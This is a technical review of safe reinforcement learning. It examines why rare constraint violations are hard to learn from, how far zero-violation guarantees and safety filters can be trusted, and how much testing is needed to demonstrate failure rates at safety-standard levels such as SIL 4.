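Even an unlimited penalty weight has no effect if the algorithm predicts no cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a budget of zero. The safe action has no reward and no cost, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The agent learns from a model of its environment, but the model's training data did not include the unsafe event, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions. The agent keeps choosing the unsafe action, and the real costs push the weight up without limit, but the penalty stays at zero because it is the weight multiplied by the predicted cost.

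### CPO: a recovery phase that ignores reward

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the budget and differ only slightly from the current policy (the trust region). If no policy in that region meets the budget, CPO switches to a recovery phase, in which it reduces cost as much as possible regardless of reward.

With a budget of exactly zero, the idealised version of CPO can never leave the recovery phase once it enters. CPO measures the difference between two policies by their KL divergence, which is infinite if the new policy rules out an action that the old one might take. Each update can therefore make a violation less likely but not impossible. In practice, CPO estimates the cost from a batch of episodes, so a batch that happens to contain no violation can end the recovery phase.

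Wagner and colleagues use a two-decision problem to show how this affects reward. In a concrete version, a robot first decides whether to enter a workshop. Entering earns a reward of 1. Once inside, the robot acts either carefully, at no cost, or carelessly, at a cost of 1. The best policy is to always enter and always act carefully.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half of entering and one half of being careless. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The recovery phase reduces this cost by making both choices less likely. With very small updates and no discounting, the chance of a careless action falls towards zero, while the chance of entering falls from one half to one third. The robot ends up almost perfectly safe but earns only a third of the available reward.

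Something similar seems to happen in larger tasks. On CarCircle, Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each policy update and the direction that would increase reward fastest. An angle below 90° means a small enough update raises reward. For CPO and its variant C-TRPO, most angles were around 90° or more, which suggests both spent much of their training in recovery.

### SB-TRPO: asking for part of the possible reduction

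SB-TRPO requires every update to achieve a fixed share, normally 75%, of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. It has no separate recovery phase. The idealised algorithm chooses the highest-reward policy that meets this requirement. If the required share were 100%, the method would reduce to CPO.

In the workshop example, the idealised update slightly raises the chance of entering at the first step, because making the robot more careful can achieve 75% of the possible cost reduction.

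In their experiments, Wagner and colleagues use an approximation that combines the best step for reward with the best step for cost. They give the cost step only as much weight as is needed for the required reduction. In the workshop, this version at first makes the robot enter less often, but it starts to make the robot enter more often once the chance of a careless action has fallen to about one in ten.

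The proof that the idealised method converges to the lowest achievable cost assumes exact knowledge of each policy's cost. The practical version has a separate guarantee that a small enough step reduces cost, but this assumes exact gradients. Both assumptions become less realistic as violations become rarer. In the main version of SB-TRPO, a batch without a violation gives a cost gradient of zero, so the algorithm devotes the whole update to reward. At one violation per 1,000 episodes, this would happen in 98% of updates. If the fastest route to the target passes close to an obstacle, these updates could push the policy back towards the obstacle until collisions were common enough to appear in the batches. Larger batches would help, but their size would have to grow in inverse proportion to the violation rate.

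### Learning from remembered violations

Many algorithms train a cost critic, a neural network that predicts future cost and can retain information about violations from earlier batches. But Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that these critics tend to underestimate that cost.

The bias arises because the algorithm tends to select actions with low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 in three cases out of four, so it averages 9. Gao and colleagues compared the critics' predictions in two algorithms, CPO and a Lagrangian method, with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under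 the same policy. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost during training.

Their remedy, MICE, stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. It then adds a cost to any new state that resembles them, and adjusts the amount depending on whether the critic's recent estimates were too low or too high. Adding a fixed amount to the estimates instead led to lower reward, and adding 5 caused more violations than adding 3. The benefit therefore seems to come from choosing which estimates to raise.

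Gao and colleagues used a budget of 25 in most of their tests. They report "zero constraint violations" in tasks with a speed limit, meaning that the average cost stayed within that budget, which still allows unsafe steps. They also trained a policy on one navigation task with a budget of zero and report that it stayed within that budget.

MICE probably would not keep working at very low violation rates. Its memory comes from the previous policy, so there is little to store if that policy rarely violates the constraint. The method also compares the critic's estimates with sampled episodes, and if none of them contains a violation, a correct estimate of a small risk looks too high. Gao and colleagues prove that their cost estimates converge, but the proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

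Underestimated cost can't fully explain violations, because the main version of SB-TRPO uses no critic and still has violations in 21% to 34% of its episodes on the Push and Goal tasks. Critics can also overestimate cost. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) addresses over-conservative critics by using the critic's uncertainty to decide how cautious it should be. It reports about 40% fewer violations with competitive or higher reward, which is a useful improvement but only 0.2 orders of magnitude.

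Another option is to store past experience and train repeatedly on the most important parts. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prioritizes samples with extreme rewards or costs, and uses a statistical model of the tail to limit the probability of a violation. One severe event can then affect many updates, but the method still needs severe events to occur, or at least milder ones from which the model can extrapolate.

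### Costs that warn before a violation

A denser cost avoids the shortage by penalising something more common than the violation. If a robot collides in one episode out of 1,000 but comes too close to an obstacle in 300, a batch of 20 episodes contains about six with near misses. The safety margin in *AutoCost* worked this way. The combined cost never reached zero, so the algorithms kept receiving a signal after violations had disappeared from their training curves.

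The design of the warning affects both violations and reward. He et al. tried a cost equal to the change in distance from the nearest obstacle, positive when the robot approached and negative when it moved away. Neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, because negative costs could offset positive ones. A fixed cost for every step that did not move the robot farther away reduced violations to zero or nearly zero, but reward dropped sharply.

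A denser cost also assumes that violations have warning signs, and that a policy with fewer warnings will have fewer violations. This is reasonable for a stationary obstacle the robot can detect from a distance, but much less so for a person who steps out from behind a shelf or an obstacle the sensors miss, because there may be no near misses to penalise.

### Restarting from difficult situations

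If the simulator can save and restore its state, training episodes can start in a difficult situation. Suppose a robot enters a narrow gap in one episode out of 1,000 and collides there half the time. A normal run of 20,000 episodes would contain about ten such collisions. Starting 1,000 episodes in the gap would produce about 500.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduces RARE, a framework that uses restarts of this kind. RARE keeps an archive of states that the agent has visited and regularly runs the policy from them to estimate its performance. One version restarts more often from states with high regret, where the current result falls furthest short of the best one. The other chooses restarts at random from the archive but trains more often on stored experience with high regret. Neither version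 looks for failures directly. High regret may indicate danger if the designer measures performance by the probability of reaching the goal, but it may only mean that the robot is slow if the measure is total reward.

Gros and colleagues tested RARE on problems with discrete states and actions. Scherer (2025) adapted it to Safety-Gymnasium in a bachelor's thesis, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, and had to modify the software so it could restore earlier states. In the Circle task, RARE often improved the average survival probability or reduced the variation in performance. Scherer describes the results in the Goal task as preliminary. The size of the benefit depended on the robot, the task and the reward.

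Restarts can make a danger common in training, but only after the agent has encountered it. A situation that arises in one episode out of a million has about a 2% chance of appearing in a run of 20,000 episodes, and if it doesn't appear, it never enters the archive of states to restart from. A designer could place the robot in such situations deliberately, but would have to think of them first. Restarts also change how often each danger occurs, so the violation rate in restarted episodes is not the rate to expect in normal use.

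### Evidence below one violation per thousand episodes

There is very little evidence that any of these remedies works below one violation per 1,000 episodes. On the navigation tasks with obstacles, SB-TRPO's lowest violation rate is 21%, which is 210 times that level. The zero-cost curves in *AutoCost* are more encouraging, but a violation that occurs once in 1,000 episodes could be missing from them. The comparison that Gao and colleagues use to check their critic would have the same problem, because 1,000 episodes would contain only one violation on average.

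The best numerical evidence comes from HopperVelocity, where SB-TRPO has a mean cost of 0.00028. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, at most about one in 3,600 of the episodes averaged contained a violation, although the number of distinct episodes is unclear. CPO has a mean cost of zero on the same task with slightly more reward, so such a low cost does not require SB-TRPO's remedy. The task is also unusually favourable, because a robot under a fixed speed limit doesn't have to learn about each rare danger separately.

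## What do guarantees of zero violation guarantee?

Training runs contain too few violations to teach a policy to be extremely safe, so some researchers try to prove safety instead. They use similar words for very different claims:

- the average cost per episode stays within a positive budget;
- the cost of every single episode stays within the budget;
- the probability of a violation stays below a stated bound;
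- the system never enters a failure state.

*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) similarly divides the field into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees.

Experimental papers vary just as much in what they count as a violation. When Gao and colleagues report "zero constraint violations", they mean that the average cost stayed within their budget of 25. Their theory likewise only limits how far one update can push the average above the budget. Other papers count every violation, so readers have to check each paper's definition.

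### An average within the budget

Some Lagrangian methods provably keep the average cost within the budget by training against a slightly stricter one. If the real limit is 25, training to a limit of 24 leaves a margin of one unit for estimation errors, but the policy may still commit safety violations in every episode.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) enforces a limit on average cost without a penalty weight. For each action, the method estimates the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after it. The agent keeps a running budget and may take only actions for which this estimate fits within the budget. If every action has a predictable result, the agent can subtract each cost from the budget as it occurs.

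Tracking the exact remaining budget fails when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent with a budget of 0.5 can repeatedly take a gamble that has a 50% chance of costing one unit. The expected cost is 0.5, so the gamble is allowed. If the gamble costs nothing, the budget is still 0.5 and the agent may gamble again. It can continue until it loses, which makes its average cost 1, twice the budget. Subtracting the expected cost of each gamble from the budget, whatever the outcome, would stop the agent after one. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a quantity other than the exact remaining budget when outcomes are random.

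Their guarantee relies on correct estimates of the lowest future cost, which a neural network has to learn from data. One of their tests uses historical records of ships in the Singapore Strait, where nobody can learn by trial and error. Such records presumably contain few collisions, so the network has few examples of the costs that matter most.

### A budget that holds in every episode

The almost-sure constraint in *Saute RL* applies to every episode, but a budget of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps in each one.

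When the budget is zero, there is no need to track how much of it remains. The test used by Brahmanage and Kumar then allows only actions after which some policy has an expected future cost of zero. An expected cost of zero rules out any violation, so the problem becomes finding the actions that leave a safe way to continue, as a safety filter does.

### A bound on the probability of a violation

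*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) calculates an upper bound on the failure probability of a trained policy. Its method, MOSAIC, needs an exact model of the environment and a list of possible faults with their probabilities. In the paper's tests, the only fault is that the controller carries out an action twice, with probability 0.2.

MOSAIC divides the possible states into boxes, each covering a range of positions and speeds. It splits each box until the neural network chooses the same action everywhere in it, or until the box reaches a minimum size. It then works out which boxes the system could move to next, overestimating the possibilities. A model checker (a program that analyses every path through a finite model) finds the highest probability of reaching a failure state. The true probability can't be higher, because the model includes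 everything the real system could do.

Bacci and Parker applied this to a pendulum and to a pole balanced on a cart. The bound was zero for some of the pendulum's starting states. But the calculations covered only seven time steps, whereas training episodes lasted up to 1,000. A 1,000-step episode contains about 143 seven-step stretches, so the bound could grow 143-fold. Each new stretch would also have to start in a state for which the bound is known.

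A shield can apply a similar calculation while the agent operates. Krasowski describes one that blocks any action riskier than a chosen threshold. If that risk is the chance that a single action causes a failure, the total risk grows with the number of actions. A robot that takes 50 actions per second takes 180,000 per hour, so guaranteeing at most 10⁻⁸ failures per hour by adding up the risks would require a threshold of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ per action.

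#### Certificates from sampled runs

When no exact model is available, researchers can use sampled runs to bound the probability of a violation. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) does this with barrier certificates, which are functions that are non-negative in a region considered safe and stay non-negative after each step. The method fits one strict and one lenient certificate to 1,000 sampled runs and calculates lower and upper bounds on the violation probability, with a stated confidence of 99.9%. It then generates states that lie between the two certificates' safe regions, trains the policy further on starting states that lead there, and recalculates the bounds.

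The extra training narrowed the range from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18 for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, and from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15 for the pole on a cart. Even the better guarantees therefore allow a violation in about one run in six.

Better policies would improve these figures, but according to the theorem behind the method, even 1,000 runs without a violation would support a bound no lower than about 0.7%. The simplified formula that Prashant and Easwaran use is too optimistic in this case, because it gives a bound of exactly zero for a certificate with one adjustable parameter and no violations.

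They also assume that the sampled runs represent the agent's runs in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, but it is the one most likely to fail when a robot moves to a new building.

### How a safety filter works

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, makes the strongest claim. It defines a safety-critical Markov decision process, which replaces the cost budget with a set of failure states that the agent must avoid forever with probability one. A safety filter enforces this during training and in deployment.

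#### The safe set

An agent that avoids failure states one step at a time can still reach a state from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop. If it is still moving at full speed 1.5 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision.

The safe set contains only states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever random events occur. Oh and colleagues use the largest such set. They prove that no policy that depends only on the current state is guaranteed to avoid failure if it starts outside the set.

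#### The test and the replacement

Before each action, the filter checks whether every possible next state lies in the safe set. If so, the action goes ahead unchanged. If not, the filter substitutes an action that passes the check.

Suppose the robot is 2.1 metres from the wall, still moving at 2 metres per second, and chooses an action every tenth of a second.

| Proposed action | Distance left after the step | Distance needed to stop | Result |
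|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 1.895 m | 2.205 m | Replaced by braking |
| Keep the same speed | 1.9 m | 2 m | Replaced by braking |
| Brake | 1.905 m | 1.805 m | Allowed |

A perfect filter allows every safe action and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, but the definition does not specify which safe action to use.

#### Why the filter need not reduce performance

Oh and colleagues prove three results for a perfect filter. First, the agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever algorithm trains it. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in place. Third, a policy that is optimal with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails, as long as it runs through the same filter.

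The third result follows from treating the filter as part of the environment. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. An agent that can propose any action therefore has the same options as one restricted to safe actions, so the highest achievable reward is the same, even if the agent has no information about the filter.

The result compares performance with that of the best safe policy, and an unsafe policy might earn more reward. It describes performance after successful training and gives no limit on how long training takes. The convergence result covers methods such as Q-learning with a table of values, but deep reinforcement learning mostly lacks convergence proofs even without a filter.

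The filter also has to be permissive enough, because one that never lets a robot move is safe but useless. The third result holds if the filter blocks every unsafe action and allows every action the best safe policy would take, even if it also blocks some other safe actions.

#### Results in Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with the Car robot. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a target without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle quickly without crossing the wall. The pillars and walls stayed in the same places.

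Both filters used a fallback policy that had learned to avoid failure. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether the current state was safe. The other used a rollout, which simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the simulated robot nearly stopped, since a stationary robot can't hit a fixed obstacle.

The rollout filter allowed no violations in five training runs on either task. Each run lasted 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. The neural-network filter allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with CPO or with an unfiltered algorithm that ended the episode at each violation. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, and the rollout filter led to the highest reward in the Circle task. CPO caught up in the Goal task after much longer training.

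This combines safety and reward better than most of the learned policies in earlier experiments did, but the filter had several advantages. According to the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the fallback policy trained beforehand for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as a training run for the task. The count of zero violations excludes that phase, and a policy that learns to avoid failure by trial and error normally fails some of the time while learning.

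The rollout filter also needs a simulator that predicts the robot's movements correctly. A benchmark provides one because its environment is itself a simulator, but a real robot would have to rely on a model that differs from the world in some ways. Stopping would also be less reliably safe for a real robot or car, because a person can walk into a stationary robot, or a truck can hit a car that stops on a motorway.

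### What must be known beforehand

To obtain the full guarantee from Oh and colleagues, engineers must know or establish the following:

- which states count as failures;
- every result that each action could have in each state;
- that the system starts in the safe set;
- that the environment's behaviour does not change over time;
- that a perfect filter exists.

The filter must also know the current state, which is easier with Safety Gym's ideal sensors than on a real robot. Oh and colleagues say that the standard method for calculating the safe set does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. The Goal task has 72 observation values, so they had to approximate the set with neural networks.

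Krasowski explains why the first two items are hard for vehicles. Engineers usually have a model of the vehicle, but they don't know what other road users will do. If they allow for every conceivable movement by those road users, the only action they can verify as safe at a city junction may be to stand still. A formal definition of safety may also have to include traffic rules, in addition to avoiding collisions.

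#### Possible but very unlikely events

The guarantee must cover every possible event, however unlikely. This is difficult when the model includes random disturbances with no upper limit, such as Gaussian noise in a vehicle's movements, because a large enough gust could push the vehicle into an obstacle from anywhere. The safe set might then be empty. Krasowski notes that only probabilistic guarantees are possible for such disturbances. Oh and colleagues instead assume that disturbances have a known limit, as they say engineers often do when designing real systems.

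Hardware failures create the same problem. If the model includes a one-in-a-billion chance that the brakes fail, the safe set must exclude every state in which brake failure would make a collision unavoidable. A robot that relies on its brakes could then hardly move. For a guarantee with probability one to be useful, the model must therefore usually leave out such faults, but functional-safety standards set numerical targets for these random hardware failures.

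### How the assumptions cap the guarantee

The failure probability of the whole system depends on the assumptions as well as on the theorem:

P(failure) ≤ P(assumptions fail) + P(failure, given that the assumptions hold).

A perfect filter makes the last term zero. But if engineers know only that the model is right with probability 0.999, the bound is still 10⁻³, and a stronger theorem can't lower it.

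This bound limits the level of safety that a zero-violation guarantee can establish. The actual failure rate may be much lower, since a wrong model does not always lead to a collision, but justifying a tighter bound requires evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

Suppose a robot's model has a 0.001 probability of being wrong, and a robot with a wrong model would have one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours. The expected rate is then 10⁻⁶ per hour, 100 times the loosest SIL 4 limit. To meet that limit, the failure rate under a wrong model would have to be at most 10⁻⁵ per hour. The average also obscures a systematic risk, because if the model is wrong for one robot, it is probably wrong for every robot that shares it.

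Each additional assumption weakens the bound further, because the assumptions' probabilities of failing add up. If the brakes fail once in 100 million hours, but someone runs faster than the assumed maximum speed once in 10,000 hours, the second rate accounts for almost all of the bound, and more reliable brakes would hardly change it.

The filter is still useful because it splits the problem into parts that engineers can examine separately. They can test the brakes and measure how fast people move without waiting for collisions. This resembles the calculations for aircraft components, but assumptions about people and surroundings are harder to check because no catalogue lists how often those assumptions fail.

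#### Tracking error in a quadrotor

In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) calculate how one modelling error weakens a guarantee. They train a policy for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, on a simplified model in which the drone reaches any commanded tilt immediately. In the full model, a separate controller produces the tilt, always with a slight lag. A policy that is perfectly safe in the simplified model can therefore leave the safe region in the full one.

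Their theorem gives the following bound for a run of fixed length:

P(safe throughout) ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here δ is the budget for the expected number of unsafe steps in the simplified model, e₀ is the initial difference between the commanded and actual tilt, and D is the limit on the total change in the commands over the run. α is the share of the controller's error that carries over from each step to the next, and β determines how much a change in the command adds to that error. L measures how strongly an error in tilt affects the drone's movement.

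For example, let δ = 0.01, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0.01, β = 0.1, D = 0.3 and α = 0.8. The tracking term is then 0.02, and the drone stays safe with probability at least 0.97. Reducing δ to zero would raise this bound only to 0.98. If δ stays at 0.01 but the controller is slower (α = 0.9), the tracking term doubles and the bound drops to 0.95. Once δ is small enough, a better controller improves the guarantee more than a safer policy does.

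Rabiei and colleagues tested the policy with controllers of different speeds and amounts of damping, using 100 starting conditions for each. Violations occurred only with the slower, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tracking errors.

The experiment supports the general relationship but does not test the bound itself, because the equations for the simulated drone contain no random noise. Without noise, two slightly different tilts always lead to two different next states, so no finite L satisfies the theorem's assumption.

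The training also uses a looser constraint than the theorem. The theorem limits the total number of unsafe steps to δ, but the training applies δ to the fraction of steps in a run that are unsafe. With δ = 0.025, the training allows about 2.5% of steps to be unsafe, the same share as a budget of 25 in 1,000 steps.

### The claims compared

The table lists the smallest violation probability that each result supports. The figures for test runs without violations are upper limits at 95% confidence.

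| Claim | Main assumptions | Setting tested | Smallest violation probability supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost within a positive budget (Brahmanage and Kumar) | Correct estimates of the lowest future cost | Grid worlds, standard data sets, ship navigation | None for a budget of 1 or more |
| Failure probability below a calculated bound (Bacci and Parker) | Exact environment model; known fault probabilities | Simulated pendulum and pole on a cart | Zero from some starting states, but only for 7 steps |
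| Violation probability below a bound with 99.9% confidence (Prashant and Easwaran) | Safe starting states; sampled runs represent deployment | Simulated Ant and pole on a cart | 0.18 and 0.15 per run |
| Safety carries over from a simplified model (Rabiei and colleagues) | Limited tracking error; small errors have small effects | Simulated quadrotor, 100 starts per controller | No figure from the theorem; about 0.03 per run from the tests with the better controllers |
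| Failure states never entered (Oh and colleagues) | Perfect filter; all possible results of actions known; safe start | Simulated Car robot with fixed obstacles | Zero if the assumptions hold; about 0.006 (Goal) and 0.004 (Circle) per 1,000 steps from the tests |

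## How small a failure rate can an evaluation demonstrate?

In the quadrotor experiment by Rabiei and colleagues, 100 runs without a violation support only an upper limit of about 3% on the violation probability per run. The same calculation works for any number of episodes, and it shows that demonstrating the failure rates in safety standards would take far longer tests than researchers normally run.

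### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each episode contains a violation with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n episodes are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a completely clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table converts each limit to an hourly rate, assuming 20-second episodes, or 180 per hour.

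| Clean test episodes | 95% upper limit per episode | Same limit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 47 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 10 |
| 128 | 2.3% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0054 |

The policy may be much safer than the test can show, so the limit is not an estimate of its true violation probability. A good policy can also fail the test. To have a 90% chance of finishing without a violation, a policy needs a true violation probability about 28 times lower than the limit the test is meant to establish. If the experimenters decide beforehand to allow one violation, they need about 4.7/p episodes instead of 3/p to establish a limit of p.

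Showing that a policy misses a target takes far less testing than showing that it meets one. One violation in 50 episodes puts the 95% lower limit on p at about 0.1%, or 0.18 violating episodes per hour. If each of those were a dangerous failure, the policy would be at least seven orders of magnitude above the loosest SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

### How many episodes do researchers use?

Ji and colleagues used 10 evaluation iterations and three random seeds to compare SafePO with other algorithm libraries. Tomilin and colleagues tested final policies on 128 episodes and normally used ten seeds. Wagner and colleagues' results use the last 50 training episodes for each seed. They updated the policy after every 20 episodes, so those 50 come from at least three successive versions of it.

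The table shows the lowest failure rate that each evaluation could demonstrate if no episode contained a failure. Each of Ji and colleagues' iterations is assumed to be one episode, and the last 50 training episodes are treated as if they came from one policy. The last column applies the same formula to whole training runs, as if the test had correctly found every resulting policy to be safe.

| Evaluation | Episodes per policy | Upper limit per episode | Training runs | Upper limit on the share of runs that produce an unsafe policy |
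|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 10 | 26% | 3 | 63% |
| Wagner and colleagues | 50 | 5.8% | 5 | 45% |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 128 | 2.3% | 10 | 26% |

These evaluations are meant to compare algorithms by their average results. They are large enough to detect a policy that often violates its constraint, but too small to demonstrate a low failure rate.

Rounding can also hide violations. In Ji and colleagues' results for an ant-like robot that pushes a box, seven of the eight constrained algorithms have a cost of 0.00 after division by the budget of 25. Because of rounding, 0.00 could mean any cost below 0.125 units per episode. If each violating episode had a cost of one unit, nearly one episode in eight could contain a violation.

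#### Why pooling seeds does not certify a policy

Each seed produces a different policy. If five policies each complete 50 clean episodes, the 250 episodes together give an upper limit of 1.2% on the policies' average violation probability. One policy could have a violation in 5.8% of its episodes while the other four have none, and the test would still have a 5% chance of finding no violations. A company that installs one of the five therefore has evidence from only 50 episodes about the policy it is using.

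Training with more seeds instead gives a better estimate of how reliably the training method produces a good policy. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm with 20 seeds on the easiest version of every task. The 95% confidence interval on the final score extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, the interval still extended about 30% to either side with 20 seeds because the agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

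Choosing the best seed after the test also makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose ten policies each have a violation in 2.3% of episodes. Any one of them has a 5% chance of completing 128 clean episodes, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 40%. Experimenters who pick a policy because its test was clean should test it again on new episodes.

Evaluators can pool operating hours across copies of one policy. A thousand robots running identical software for an hour each provide 1,000 hours of evidence about that software, as long as they encounter different situations.

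### How much testing do the standards' targets require?

For a rate per hour, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Showing that a policy has at most 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour therefore takes 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years, without a dangerous failure. That is 5.4 × 10¹⁰ episodes of 20 seconds each, or 5.4 × 10¹³ time steps.

By the same arithmetic, a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that driverless cars cause no more than one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 40 miles per hour would take more than eight years to drive that far.

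Engineers knew about this problem long before safe reinforcement learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. The average time to its first failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years, but the paper notes that test budgets for such expensive systems rarely cover more than ten copies. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concludes that no method could validate such low failure rates in systems that depend on complex software.

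According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, while another part recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

#### Tests per demand

Targets set per demand can be much easier to test. The loosest SIL 4 limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, so 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to demonstrate it. At 20 seconds each, they would take about a week. Butler and Finelli find a similar effect for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input per month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days.

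This helps with a learned policy only if the policy acts on rare demands, like an emergency shutdown, rather than steering a robot continuously, and if the tests reproduce the situations in which those demands arise. Some per-demand targets are also very strict. Littlewood and Strigini's *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) cites a proposed British nuclear reactor whose protection system may fail on at most one demand in a billion. Demonstrating that by testing would take three billion demands without a failure.

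### Can a fast simulator do the hours?

Simulation runs much faster than real time. Tomilin and colleagues measured about a million time steps per second for CRAX on a single H100 graphics processor, in a navigation task and a speed-limit task. With a simulated humanoid, CRAX peaked at about 340,000 steps per second. Safety-Gymnasium reached between 3,000 and 20,000 on the same machine.

The table gives the time needed for each target, assuming steps of 0.02 seconds and no violations. It excludes the time needed to compute the policy's actions.

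| Target | Failure-free exposure | In real time | CRAX, 1 million steps per second | Safety-Gymnasium, 20,000 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (loosest SIL 1 limit) | 3 × 10⁵ hours | 34 years | 15 hours | 31 days |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour (loosest SIL 4 limit) | 3 × 10⁸ hours | 34,000 years | 1.7 years | 86 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic condition, airliner) | 3 × 10⁹ hours | 340,000 years | 17 years | 860 years |

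A hundred processors could therefore complete the SIL 4 test in about a week, so Butler and Finelli's objection that nobody can run enough test hours no longer holds for a simple simulated robot. Littlewood and Strigini conceded in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results can be trusted completely.

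Both doubts apply to safe reinforcement learning benchmarks. The cost function decides what counts as a violation, and in the level 1 Goal tasks of Safety Gym it does not penalize a robot for knocking over the vase. Even fifty billion episodes without a recorded violation would not show how often the robot does so. When Tomilin and colleagues wrote their paper, the physics engine that CRAX runs on did not support certain types of collision between rigid bodies. Ji and colleagues caution that results from Safety-Gymnasium may not transfer well to real safety-critical uses, and leave tests on physical robots to future work.

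If a simulator omits even a rare condition, a test can miss a failure rate far above the limit. Suppose a warehouse floor is wet for one hour in 10,000, and on a wet floor the robot slides into someone once per 100 hours. Wet floors alone then cause one collision per million hours, 100 times the SIL 4 limit. If the simulator has no wet floors, the robot can complete all 3 × 10⁸ hours without a collision, and running the test for longer will not reveal the problem.

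A simulated test can establish a very low failure rate in the simulator. To apply that rate to the real robot, engineers need evidence that any dangerous events the simulator omits happen no more often than the target allows. That evidence has to come from real-world testing, which is expensive per hour.

### Testing, fixing and testing again

Software developers normally fix each fault they find, so the program becomes more reliable during testing. Reliability growth models use the times between failures to predict the latest version's reliability. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six experimental programs to estimate how long this process would take to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. Even if the model's trend continued that far, finding just the last necessary fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

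Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and those that remain are harder to find and less worth fixing. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time increased nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

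Retraining a policy to fix a failure is riskier than correcting one line of a program, which can often be done without affecting the rest of the code. Further training can change a neural network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an ordinary software fix could introduce a new fault of unlimited severity, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be a long period of operation without failures. The count of failure-free episodes should therefore restart from zero after retraining.

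### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

The zero-failure bound uses no prior knowledge of the policy. Engineers usually have some, for example from a proof, a safety filter or the service record of a similar machine, and Bayesian statistics can combine it with test results. Conservative Bayesian inference does this while assuming the worst about everything the engineers haven't specified.

As an example, suppose engineers are 90% confident before testing that a robot's dangerous failure rate is practically zero. They know nothing about the other 10% of cases. The most pessimistic assumption is that the rate in those cases is only just above the limit b, because a worse robot would probably fail during the test and reveal itself. After t hours without a failure, their confidence that the rate is within the limit is

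0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−bt)).

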